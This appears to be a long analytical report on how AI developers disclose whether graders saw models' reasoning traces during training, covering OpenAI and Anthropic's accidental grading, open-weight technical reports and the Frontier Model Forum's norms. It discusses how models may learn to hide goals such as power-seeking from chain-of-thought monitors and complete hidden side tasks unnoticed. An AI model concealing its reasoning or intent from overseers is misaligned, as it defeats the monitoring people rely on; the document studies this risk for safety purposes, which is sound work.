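OpenAI's policy is to try to avoid grading its own models' reasoning traces during reinforcement learning. But graders accidentally had access to traces in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, as Redwood Research describes. OpenAI kept the policy and said it was working on better internal processes to prevent further accidents. Outsiders can therefore learn from the policy what OpenAI intended for a given model, but they need a separate statement to learn what happened.

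### The claim about GPT-6 Astra

The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains no such statement. It explains that OpenAI's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, can produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond, and learn to refine their thinking and recognise mistakes. The earlier card for o3 and o4-mini describes reinforcement learning and long chains of thought in nearly the same words. The Astra section identifies the training method, but not what the graders scored or what they could read.

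OpenAI is more informative in the section on monitorability, where it discusses why Astra controls its reasoning trace so much better than earlier models: "We are fairly confident that there are no significant direct CoT grading pressures."

This statement is only about direct pressure from grading, so it doesn't cover example traces in supervised fine-tuning or spillover. OpenAI gives no threshold for "significant". The word could mean that graders saw very few traces, or that they saw many but the traces hardly changed the scores, and an outsider would want different follow-up evidence in each case. OpenAI also seems less sure of this claim than of the next one, since it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the difference in controllability.

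OpenAI wrote the sentence to rule out one possible cause of an unwelcome rise in the model's controllability. It was not part of a routine report on grading, which OpenAI would publish for every model whether or not controllability had risen.

OpenAI found that Astra's controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with its previous models. If direct grading was not the cause, indirect pressures from that stage are worth investigating. OpenAI says it improved Astra's alignment partly by changing its grading during reinforcement learning. Graders that penalise more kinds of misbehaviour in the output could cause spillover, but OpenAI's own evidence points to a different explanation. Controllability rose together with the ability to act or answer without written reasoning, so both may be effects of a more capable model. OpenAI is still investigating the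 causes.

The claim about graders can also be true even though another model reads the traces. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with tools, including training runs, and its monitors see the chain of thought. A monitor becomes a grader only if its verdict is used in the reward. However, OpenAI also uses monitoring to find ways to improve its models. It could honestly deny any direct grading, but its fixes could still select for problems that traces don't reveal, as Korbak and colleagues warned.

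OpenAI is looking into training schemes that encourage monitorability without teaching obfuscation. If it adopts one that scores the reasoning trace, it will have to stop saying that there is no significant direct grading, even if the traces become more informative. OpenAI also says that it will not let monitoring degrade beyond a limit without new ways to show that alignment generalises, but it doesn't state the limit.

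### OpenAI's guidelines for future training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practices.

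The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that, under one of the guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's reasoning. This is meant to keep models from learning to evade monitoring. The blogger thezvi lists the relevant heading as "Prevent training on chain-of-thought" in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

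The guideline sets a clearer standard than the claim about Astra, because a developer would only have to show that the graders never received the traces, without deciding whether some amount of pressure was significant. But it describes how OpenAI thinks developers should train models and does not establish that any particular run met the standard, and Astra had already been on sale for weeks.

The heading is also broader than the guideline. Taken literally, it would forbid supervised fine-tuning on traces, but The Indian Express reports that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. A developer could follow them and still use chosen examples to teach a model how to reason. A rule about automated graders would also not cover people who see traces while they rate outputs.

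Two of the other guidelines might affect traces indirectly. OpenAI suggests tuning graders to penalise models that try to exploit their training environments. Graders that don't have access to the trace must detect exploits from the model's actions and output. If they do this reliably, they train the model not to exploit the environment. If they mostly catch exploits that the model admits to in its output, they could train it to stop admitting them, and this could spill over into the trace.

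OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress. For Astra, OpenAI measured this awareness partly by reading traces. If a developer rejects each version of a model whose traces often mention testing, and adjusts the training until one passes, the final model may notice tests less often or simply mention them less often. This can happen even if no grader reads the traces, so the developer would need to disclose how it used the threshold.

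By November 2026 OpenAI was describing some of these ideas as current practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it has introduced safety cases and evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment. These evaluations could show that traces had become less useful, but they would not show an outsider whether a grader had read the traces. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the outside evaluator Apollo Research has agreed to publish a report on training incentives at OpenAI, which may provide more detail.

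### Anthropic and Google

Redwood Research notes that Anthropic also accidentally graded traces while training Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Since the grading was accidental, Anthropic presumably had some policy against it at the time. The accidents alone don't show how broad that policy was, including whether it covered supervised fine-tuning on traces.

The relevant evidence on Google is a small experiment on direct pressure, which Cheng quotes from the Gemini 4 Argon safety card. It shows that Google knew about the risk when it published the card, but not whether a grader read Argon's traces during training.

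### Do open-weight developers report more?

OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning traces from ChatGPT users. People who run an open-weight reasoning model can read its raw traces, but they still depend on the developer's account of how training shaped those traces. The technical reports that open-weight developers published in 2025 vary widely in how much they disclose.

DeepSeek was relatively clear about which of R1's graders read the trace in reinforcement learning, but less clear about the second round of supervised fine-tuning. It removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, and had a language model judge some of the outputs, but did not make clear whether that judge saw the traces. It also refers to fine-tuning its base model at this stage, so it may not have continued training the model that had just been through reinforcement learning. If it went back to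 the base model, the earlier rewards could influence R1 only through the examples that the earlier model helped produce.

The Chinese company Alibaba filtered the traces from which its Qwen3 models first learned to reason. It excluded traces that showed guesswork, traces whose reasoning was inconsistent with the final answer, and incomprehensible text. The consistency filter probably helps a monitor, because it favours reasoning that matches the final answer. The guesswork filter is less likely to help, because a model trained on the remaining traces may still guess when it doesn't know the answer, but its training included few examples of admitting to a guess.

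In the last stage of Qwen3's training, Alibaba used reinforcement learning on 20 kinds of task to improve instruction following, tool use and agreement with human preferences. It did not specify whether the preference graders were given only the final output or the reasoning as well. Chinese content rules give developers some motive to grade reasoning traces that users can read, but this isn't evidence that Alibaba did so.

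MiniMax, another Chinese developer, described much heavier direct pressure on the traces of its M1 model. It began reinforcement learning with rewards for correctness and format, then gradually added general tasks scored by reward models, trained to predict how good a response is. The reward model tended to score longer reasoning higher, so M1 learned to write more. MiniMax watched for this during training and recalibrated the reward model whenever it appeared. The disclosure is unusually useful because it covers a pressure, its unwanted effect on the trace and the attempted remedy. But readers can't tell from the length bias whether the reward model also gave higher scores to traces that looked harmless.

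The other reports leave more open:

- Moonshot AI penalised length so strongly in training Kimi K2 that the finished model writes at most a paragraph of reasoning. It also used AI feedback to align the model with preferences after the reasoning training, but did not make clear whether the reward model could read that paragraph.
- Nvidia used rewards for accuracy and format in the reasoning stage of Llama Nemotron. Its account of the later preference training does not settle whether the reward model saw the trace.
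- Zhipu AI trained three separate expert models for GLM-4.5, one each for reasoning, general conversation and agentic work, and then trained the final model to imitate them. How much direct pressure it put on the traces of any of the three is unclear.

GLM-4.5 shows why one sentence about grading may not be enough. If a grader had read traces only when Zhipu trained the agentic expert, the final model could have inherited the effects in agentic tasks, where a monitor is most useful. Tests of its reasoning on mathematics might not show any problem.

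For Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Llama Nemotron, the uncertainty is about the same part of training, in which a reward model judges responses to general requests. Reasoning is more likely to be harmful or embarrassing there than on mathematics problems, so outsiders have more reason to ask what the reward model was shown. The omission could well be innocent, since developers write these reports mainly to explain how they made a model perform well, and the reward model's exact input may have seemed a minor detail.

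Developers that release open weights have therefore described their training more fully in general, but they haven't reliably reported more about the pressures on reasoning. Alibaba described four training stages but left the question about graders open. OpenAI disclosed much less about how it trained Astra but did address direct grading. Outsiders can partly compensate by testing an open model themselves, for example to see whether it alters its reasoning when instructed to, but such tests can't identify which reward produced the result. Documents from 2025 also don't establish how the same developers train their newer models.

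### The Frontier Model Forum's recommendations

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its *Issue Brief* (27 January 2026) recommends four norms for preserving monitorability: developers should publish evaluations of monitorability, prefer not to train reasoning traces to "look nice", prefer architectures that need a written trace for long reasoning, and treat monitorability as a key safety feature when they choose algorithms and data. For example, a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but made its traces much harder to read.

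The Forum advises developers, "all else equal" and where appropriate, to avoid training the trace for any purpose other than better outputs and actions. This distinction is questionable because a developer can damage a trace while trying to improve outputs and actions. The penalty that taught Baker and colleagues' agent to conceal its plans was meant to stop it from cheating. DeepSeek's language reward for R1 goes against the Forum's advice because its purpose was readability, but it seems unlikely to teach a model to hide anything. A conflict between the reward and what the model needs to write predicts damage better than the developer's purpose does.

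The Forum allows for exceptions. It notes that process supervision might improve safety but might also require training on the trace, and that future research could support using this method even if it makes traces harder to monitor. A developer could therefore follow the brief in good faith and still apply considerable direct training pressure to a model's reasoning.

The Forum declines to recommend that developers publish their internal traces, arguing that publication would create outside pressure to "sanitize" or "curate" them. Korbak and colleagues raised a similar worry. OpenAI's use of summaries fits this position, but open-weight developers can't withhold their models' traces in this way.

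The Forum wants developers to run standard evaluations once these exist and to report the results in model cards as appropriate. OpenAI has since released datasets and reference code from its own evaluations so that others can report comparable results. It has also added results to the system cards of several older models. Some of its evaluations use private or restricted data, so outsiders can't reproduce the whole suite.

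In its brief, the Forum does not ask developers to disclose whether or how they trained on traces. A company could adopt all four norms and publish a falling monitorability score without saying whether a grader had read the model's reasoning. Outsiders couldn't tell from what the Forum asks developers to publish whether the company had followed the recommendation against making traces look nice.

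The table lists the main policies and claims, leaving out the accidental exposures and Google's experiment. A dash means the claim is purely qualitative.

| Developer or body | Claim or recommendation | Scope | Number given | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developers should not put strong direct pressure on traces | Frontier reasoning models at any company | – | March 2025 |
| OpenAI | It aims to avoid grading traces | Its own reinforcement learning | – | 2026 |
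| OpenAI | It is fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading pressure | GPT-6 Astra | – | September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Automated graders should not see traces | Frontier reinforcement learning runs | – | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Language and harmlessness rewards depended on the trace; the helpfulness reward did not | Reinforcement learning for R1 | – | 2025 |
| MiniMax | A reward model scored traces on general tasks | Reinforcement learning for M1 | – | 2025 |
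| Alibaba | It filtered example traces; whether preference graders saw traces is unclear | Qwen3 | 20 kinds of task in the last stage | 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | It strongly penalised length; whether the preference grader saw traces is unclear | Kimi K2 | At most one paragraph of reasoning | 2025 |
| Nvidia | It rewarded accuracy and format; whether the preference grader saw traces is unclear | Llama Nemotron | – | 2025 |
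| Zhipu AI | It trained separate experts and combined them; direct pressure on traces is unclear | GLM-4.5 | Three experts | 2025 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers should prefer not to train traces to look nice, and should publish evaluations | Frontier developers, all else equal | – | January 2026 |

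## What did the reports of accidental grading tell outsiders?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that they accidentally gave graders access to reasoning traces while training models they later released. Outsiders learned from these disclosures which models the errors had affected and roughly how often, but much less about whether the errors had made the traces less candid. The companies don't fully know that themselves, and the answer depends partly on how much reinforcement learning each one does, which they keep secret for commercial reasons.

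### What Anthropic reported up to April 2026

The highest share that either company has reported is about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering to a limited set of customers in April 2026. Anthropic says in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that it doesn't train against any monitoring that uses reasoning traces, with two exceptions. One was a technical error that gave reward code access to the traces in those episodes. The other was in supervised fine-tuning, where some of the examples came from earlier models' transcripts, and the filters that screened them could read the traces.

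The error occurred in three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. It had also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gives no separate percentage for either. Anthropic redacted some of this passage to protect its intellectual property, so outsiders can't tell how much of the account is missing.

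The 8% measures exposure, so it includes episodes in which the trace did not affect the reward. For example, if the task was to save a spreadsheet under a new name and the reward code only checked for the file, the score would be the same whatever the trace contained. But the trace might well affect the score from a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a response. Anthropic says that preference models were given the traces in some cases and that the error would have applied "some supervision" to the traces. It doesn't say what share of the 8% involved a preference model, which is the share that matters most for judging whether the model learned to write differently.

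The title of Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* therefore claims more than the 8% can establish when it calls this training against the trace. A model is trained against its trace only if candid reasoning lowers its reward. Some of the exposed episodes probably meet that condition, but nobody outside Anthropic can estimate how many.

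In April Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning. It thought it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to do complex work that the trace doesn't reveal and its ability to keep a secret while working. SHADE-Arena tests the second ability by having the model try to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. The model succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long traces, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the model's control over its trace. A similar in-house test, Minimal-LinuxBench, showed little difference from the previous Opus model.

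These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the exposure. Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6, which alone could explain a better score at keeping secrets. The same error had also affected Opus 4.6, so it isn't an unexposed baseline.

Anthropic also replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model did just as well. This makes it unlikely that the model hides information in its choice of words, at least in mathematics. The result doesn't show whether the model leaves things out of its reasoning, because a paraphrase would leave them out too.

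In a footnote, Anthropic describes an older pressure that the bug did not cause. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic calls this the main indirect incentive it knows of. The inheritance described earlier in general terms has therefore occurred in at least one developer's training. The models exposed to the bug could extend the chain if later models learn from their transcripts.

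Anthropic had already reported a smaller error in the training of Opus 4.6. Redwood Research puts it at less than 0.01% of samples, but thinks it could still have affected the model's behaviour because most of those samples came near the end of training. A single percentage for the whole run would not show this timing, since it counts an exposed episode in the first week the same as one in the last.

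Unlike the two technical errors, the exposure of Opus 4's traces does not seem to have been caused by a bug. The traces were visible to oversight during training, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid training on them. The matter came up in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial risk report published together with a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models. Redwood Research credits METR and Anthropic with clearing it up. If Anthropic had no settled policy at the time, the exposure didn't breach one, and counting it with the two technical errors confuses the lack of a clear decision with a failure to carry one out.

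### The revised figures in August

Anthropic returned to the subject in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic says that exposed traces had influenced the training signal, which is a stronger claim than saying that reward code could access them. It also gives estimates for several more models.

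| Model | Disclosed by April 2026 | Episodes with exposed traces "that were trained on", August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% of samples in one error; no figure for the other | 0.2% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Affected, no figure | – |
| Mythos Preview | About 8% of episodes exposed | 5.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | – | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | – | 0.27% |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | – | 2.7% |

The earlier figure for Mythos Preview, 8%, and the later one, 5.1%, probably measure different things. Anthropic had found additional leaks by August, and thezvi describes the new estimates as lower bounds, so a real fall would be odd. Developers don't always use every episode they generate to update the model, and Anthropic may have discarded some of the exposed ones. The share it trained on would then be smaller than the share in which reward code had access to traces. The quoted passage doesn't show whether this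 guess is right.

The August figures also correct a misreading of the April ones. Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's disclosure mentions in passing that Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had their traces exposed in 8% of episodes. Anthropic gave that figure in its report on Mythos Preview and said only that the same error affected the other two models, so even a careful reader could assume that 8% applied to all three. It was probably far too high for Opus 4.6, since the August estimate for that model is 0.2%.

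Anthropic also seems to take the damage more seriously now. According to thezvi, the company believes that exposure substantially reduced the monitorability of Mythos Preview, as reflected in SHADE-Arena, though it sees no sign that the traces became less faithful. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog yage.ai, likewise links the model's greater success at concealment to its exposure, which was the highest of any model. Both accounts are second-hand, and the link is only suggestive because the model with the most exposure and the best concealment score was also a large step up in capability. Retraining the model without the error and comparing the two versions would be a stronger test, but it would be very expensive for a model of this size.

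None of this changed Anthropic's formal assessment of risk. The company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low in August, but a later document on its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models attributes the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It is fairly reasonable that the accidental grading did not affect the estimate, because Anthropic had written in April that reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to find out whether it is attempting something harmful, so its safety argument did not rely heavily on traces. Redwood Research makes the same point in Anthropic's defence and declines to treat the accidental grading as typical of the company's safety work. Reporting the same amount of accidental grading would be a much more serious admission from a developer whose safety case depended on monitoring traces.

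The investment platform Webull reports that new controls are meant to bring exposure below 0.1% of episodes. The earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected under 0.01%, well within that target. Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how much damage a very small amount of pressure can do, the question OpenAI's disclosure raised.

### OpenAI's two lines of evidence

OpenAI disclosed its accidental grading in May 2026, in a post called *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. It had built a system to automatically detect training on reasoning traces, ran it on past training runs, and found that some of its graders had been reading traces. These graders were language models, so their scores could in principle depend on anything in the reasoning. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose training used the affected grader in 1.5% of episodes.

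OpenAI then argued that the exposure probably hadn't done much harm. Redwood Research reviewed the argument before publication and describes two main lines of evidence.

If a grader gives the same scores with and without the trace, then showing it the trace can't have taught the model anything. OpenAI compared the affected graders with versions that couldn't see the trace. They agreed about as often as two versions that both lacked the trace and had slightly different prompts. As far as OpenAI could measure, then, seeing the trace affected the scores no more than rewording the grader's prompt slightly.

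The second is about the trained models. OpenAI's monitorability score for them stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose traces matter more, so the only evidence for that model is that the score didn't fall while the grader had access to traces. A rerun is better evidence because a steady score could result from two opposite effects, for example if training in general made traces easier to monitor while the grader's access to them made them harder to monitor.

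The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. Learning about the exposure had made the reviewer more worried about the risk of deploying these models, and OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of that added worry. This figure is a personal judgement about risk, not the probability that the traces are intact. The reviewer tentatively gave a 3% chance to the most troubling possibility, that training had taught the models to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or something similarly alarming.

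### A penalty too rare to measure

The evidence didn't remove all of the concern because the reviewer constructed a case in which both of OpenAI's tests find no problem even though the exposure has had an important effect.

Suppose that in 0.1% of the episodes scored by the exposed grader, the model writes in its trace that it wants to gain power. The grader marks these episodes down and scores all others exactly as it would have without seeing the trace. During training, the model learns to leave out the admission but keeps the goal.

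In a run of one million episodes, the exposed grader would score 1.5%, or 15,000. The admission would appear in 15 of those. The share of all episodes that receive the penalty is

$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015$$

or 1.5 in 100,000. (Redwood Research prints the product as 1.5e-4, which is ten times too large.)

OpenAI's comparison of graders would be very unlikely to detect this. In 10,000 comparisons, the grader that sees the trace would disagree with the one that doesn't about ten times. The reviewer thinks two graders without the trace could plausibly disagree in 3% of cases, or 300 times in the same sample, just because their prompts differ. Ten more disagreements would be too few to notice. The monitorability score would not change either, because the rest of the model's reasoning is as open as before.

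A third kind of evidence, transcripts from early in training, could rule the case out. If OpenAI's staff, or models searching for anomalies, had read enough of them, they would probably have noticed a model that announced a wish for power once in every thousand episodes. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered the scenario unlikely, but they could not share their reasons. Outsiders therefore have only an assurance, which may be sound but would be less convincing for milder remarks that nobody was looking for, such as complaints about oversight.

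Even in this case, the model's traces might remain useful for stopping harm. The reviewer expects that the model would still reveal a damaging action in its reasoning when it attempted one, since training had suppressed only the statement of its goals. But the developer would lose early evidence that the model had those goals, and might then deploy the model more widely or train later models on its outputs.

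The reviewer also describes a more diffuse case, in which the grader mostly ignores the trace, but 1% of the time access to it shifts the score by one point on a ten-point scale. OpenAI's comparison could miss this too, given the ordinary disagreement between prompts. The reviewer is less worried about this case because pressure spread over so many kinds of reasoning would probably lower the monitorability score before it became dangerous.

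### How weak pressure adds up

Both cases depend on the length of training. Write $S$ for the score that the grader would have given without the trace, and $D$ for the difference that the trace makes, so that the reward is $R = S + D$. The policy gradient then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(S - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(c, y \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[D\,\nabla \log \pi(c, y \mid x)\right]$$

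The left-hand part is the training that would have happened anyway, and the right-hand part, which is proportional to $D$, is what the exposure adds. If the trace affects the score only slightly, the exposure changes the model only slightly in each episode. But if the grader's preference is consistent, these small changes point in the same direction and accumulate over the run, whereas random differences between scores tend to cancel.

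Redwood Research's reviewer turns this into a rough rule. Compare how much the scores vary because of the trace with how much they vary in total, using the standard deviation for both. If the run has $N$ episodes, the exposure changes the traces about as much as a run of

$$N_{\text{equivalent}} \approx N \times \frac{\sigma_D}{\sigma_R}$$

episodes in which the trace accounted for all of the variation in the score. Suppose the trace contributes one ten-thousandth of the spread in scores, far too little for OpenAI's comparison to detect. Over a billion episodes, that would be equivalent to 100,000 episodes of grading on the trace alone.

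The rule follows from the simplest form of policy gradient when the model changes very little at each step. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against it but suspects that reinforcement learning teams at frontier companies know much more. The rule converts a long period of weak pressure into a short period of strong pressure, but it can't be used to predict what the strong pressure would do. Baker and colleagues' agent learned concealment only late in its training, and the equivalent of 100,000 episodes might come before or after such a turning point, depending on the model and the tasks.

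Counting the penalties is simpler when an admission is rare. The table applies the same percentages to training runs of three sizes, measured in tokens. The largest, ten trillion, is the reviewer's guess at how many tokens GPT-5.4 Thinking's training might have involved, and the two smaller sizes are for comparison.

| Tokens in the whole run | In episodes scored by the exposed grader (1.5%) | Trace changes the score in 1% of those | Trace changes the score in 0.1% of those |
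|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1.5 billion | 15 million | 1.5 million |
| 1 trillion | 15 billion | 150 million | 15 million |
| 10 trillion | 150 billion | 1.5 billion | 150 million |

If we also assume that an episode averages 10,000 tokens, the last column corresponds to 150 penalised episodes in the smallest run and 15,000 in the largest. A model would plausibly learn little from 150. In the spillover experiment described earlier, 10,000 episodes with a penalty on the output were enough to make a small model's traces noticeably less open. That penalty applied to a much more frequent behaviour, so the comparison is loose, but 15,000 episodes is too many to dismiss. OpenAI's 1.5% is consistent with either total.

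The reviewer's multiplication error matters less than it might seem. The reviewer suggests that OpenAI's training may be so large that, even multiplied by 1.5e-4, it would exceed the reinforcement learning in almost any published study of how quickly monitorability declines. The correct product for the rare admission is ten times smaller, so the claim is correspondingly weaker. But 1.5e-4 is correct if the trace changes 1% of the scores, and OpenAI's comparison can't rule that out either.

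The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Anthropic's 5.1% for Mythos Preview looks worse than OpenAI's 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but if OpenAI's run was ten times as long, it had about three times as many exposed episodes. Nobody outside the two companies knows how the lengths of the runs compare. The reviewer considers the scale of training the most important fact missing from OpenAI's post. OpenAI left it out because it is commercially sensitive.

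OpenAI partly made up for this by giving a comparison instead of the number of affected samples. It ran several experiments in which it deliberately graded traces, and reported that all but one affected more samples than the accidental grading did in any released model. In those experiments, the pressure was not enough to change the properties OpenAI looked at, such as how confident the traces sounded. The reviewer found this compelling for those properties. It is less reassuring about rare admissions of bad intent, which might be much more or much less sensitive to grading than a confident tone. The reviewer would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with traits of that kind.

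### What a policy and a review could establish

OpenAI had a policy against grading reasoning traces when it made these errors. Until it scanned its old training runs, its staff could have said in good faith, but wrongly, that graders did not read the models' reasoning. Informed outsiders didn't know either. Shortly before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood Research had applauded the company for apparently keeping its traces free from training pressure. Redwood based this on how openly o3 described its intent to misbehave, and on reports that people at OpenAI were working hard to protect the traces. Both observations may well have been accurate, but they weren't evidence about what every grader in later training runs had received.

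Anthropic's experience supports the same conclusion. In a passage quoted by thezvi, the company says it previously believed that almost all sources of exposure were gone, then discovered more. Redwood Research speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for keeping traces out of all of them. It estimates that noticing the main error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that a process to catch most such errors in advance would have taken a couple of weeks of work. If those estimates are even roughly right, the errors lasted because checking had low priority, and a developer's general competence is a poor guide to whether it has checked.

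The reports of accidental grading affect how much weight a denial should get. "We do not grade reasoning traces" can mean that a developer told its engineers not to, or that it checked its graders' inputs and found no traces. OpenAI said it was fairly confident about GPT-6 Astra about four months after disclosing its detection system. The statement is therefore more credible than it would have been a year earlier, and its hedge seems to reflect experience more than evasion.

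The review also changed what OpenAI published. The draft initially lacked crucial information, and some of its main claims were hard to evaluate. Redwood Research says that OpenAI then edited the post to answer all of the reviewer's most important questions. OpenAI staff discussed the issues in detail, so the omissions were probably not an attempt to hide anything. People who know a training run well may not realise which facts an outsider needs. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) also includes edits that the company made in response to its reviewers. METR received the redacted text as well and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate.

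Redwood's review had limits that METR partly avoided through its access. The reviewer worked from OpenAI's draft and conversations with its staff, and OpenAI withheld the scale of the training and its reasons for dismissing the rare-admission scenario. The reviewer says the verdict depends on how a reader treats such gaps. Someone who assumes the missing facts support OpenAI will find the post very reasonable. Someone who goes only by the evidence shown, which is close to what the reviewer did, will find it somewhat weaker, because in several places OpenAI says that something is fine without showing why. Someone who suspects that OpenAI reported selectively to reassure people has no reason to be convinced.

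## What would an adequate report contain?

An adequate report would list every training signal with access to a model's reasoning, what each one rewarded, how much of the training it affected, and how the developer checked this. Outsiders could then judge whether training is likely to have made the reasoning traces less candid. None of the disclosures described so far contains all of this, and the main public requests to developers are for different things.

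### What people have asked for

The most direct request came from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who in 2025 asked AI companies to disclose whether they train against the chain of thought and, if so, how. Ideally, they would publish enough for others to reach their own conclusions about obfuscation. A company worried about its intellectual property could instead give the details to third parties without a conflict of interest, such as METR, who would then publish their conclusions.

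Greenblatt also compared what four developers had said. He found nothing on the question from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. OpenAI had told METR that GPT-5 had faced no direct training pressure to hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning. Greenblatt gave OpenAI credit for this but thought that such general assurances still left outsiders relying on trust. He found Anthropic's silence notable because its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was otherwise thorough and had a section on the faithfulness of reasoning. He took the omission as some evidence that Anthropic did train against reasoning traces, but allowed that it might just not have addressed the question yet.

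This comparison soon went out of date. Anthropic addressed the question in its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, but a reader noticed that the Opus 4.5 card left it out again. On 5 December 2025 Anthropic added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 card, saying it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought.

Greenblatt wasn't asking companies to stop training against traces. He thought some kinds might be harmless, and that one method could be worth using even if it caused some obfuscation.

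In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues had instead recommended that developers create standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards along with the methods and limitations, and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. For example, a developer might return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training, or accept a small fall if supervising the reasoning made the model much better aligned.

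They discuss direct and indirect pressures at length, but as a subject for research, because nobody knew which kinds and amounts a model could undergo without serious damage. The only development choice they suggest documenting in a system card is the use of a new architecture whose reasoning can't be monitored. A developer could therefore follow all their recommendations without describing any of the rewards used in training.

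### Why "we do not train against the chain of thought" is ambiguous

A developer would need more than one sentence to satisfy Greenblatt, because the phrase "train against the chain of thought" is ambiguous. "Train" could mean reinforcement learning alone or include supervised fine-tuning. "Against" could refer only to penalties for bad thoughts or to any signal that depends on the reasoning trace. "The chain of thought" could mean a separate reasoning field or all the reasoning that a model writes.

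Two statements that OpenAI made in August 2025 show how much the wording matters. The assurance about GPT-5 ruled out only pressure to hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning, so it would be true even if OpenAI had penalised long traces. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that OpenAI decided not to put "any direct optimization pressure" on the traces of its two open-weight models. A length penalty would make that statement false. A commenter on Greenblatt's post worried that outsiders would read a carefully worded denial broadly when the developer meant only that it hadn't repeated the experiment by Baker and colleagues.

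Five practices test what the sentence means.

**Supervised training on filtered traces.** Suppose a developer samples traces from a model, discards some of them and fine-tunes the model on the rest. No grader has given any trace a low score, but the effect can be the same. Let $f(c)$ be 1 if the filter keeps trace $c$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p$ be the share of traces it keeps for a given prompt. The first update then points in the direction

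$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(c \mid x) \mid f(c) = 1\right] = \frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(f(c) - p)\,\nabla \log \pi(c \mid x)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the policy gradient from earlier, with the filter's decision as the reward and $p$ as the baseline. If the filter discards traces that mention cheating, the model becomes less likely to produce them. The equation is not exact when the traces come from another model, but the new model still learns from traces selected for not mentioning cheating. Greenblatt pointed out a less obvious version, in which a developer keeps revising the examples until the trained model's traces show less misalignment.

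A length penalty depends on the length of the reasoning trace but not on its content, so a developer could reasonably deny training "against" the reasoning. But Korbak and colleagues count such a penalty as direct supervision and warn that it might lead a model to skip important steps.

DeepSeek's language-consistency reward for R1 also puts direct pressure on the reasoning trace, though it probably helps a monitor. "Training against the trace" describes this case poorly, but a developer that used such a reward could not truthfully say that nothing in training depended on the trace.

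A developer whose grader can read the trace but has instructions to ignore it might say that it grades only the answer. There is reason to doubt that claim. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that weak model judges often accepted wrong answers when fluent reasoning came with them. Strong judges made some use of the reasoning as evidence, but reasoning that merely looked good misled them too. An instruction to ignore the trace might reduce this effect. If some of the effect remains, training rewards the model for writing persuasive reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is candid.

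**A model may reason in its visible output.** Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 explains that users can switch extended thinking on or off. With it off, any reasoning the model writes down has to go in the response, where graders normally look. In an appendix to a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt guesses that this matters more than Anthropic's accidents. He thinks Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't distinguish sharply between the thinking field and the output and sometimes think in the output. Grading the output then means grading the reasoning too, even if a developer can truthfully say that no grader has ever read the thinking field.

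The table applies three possible meanings of the sentence to these practices.

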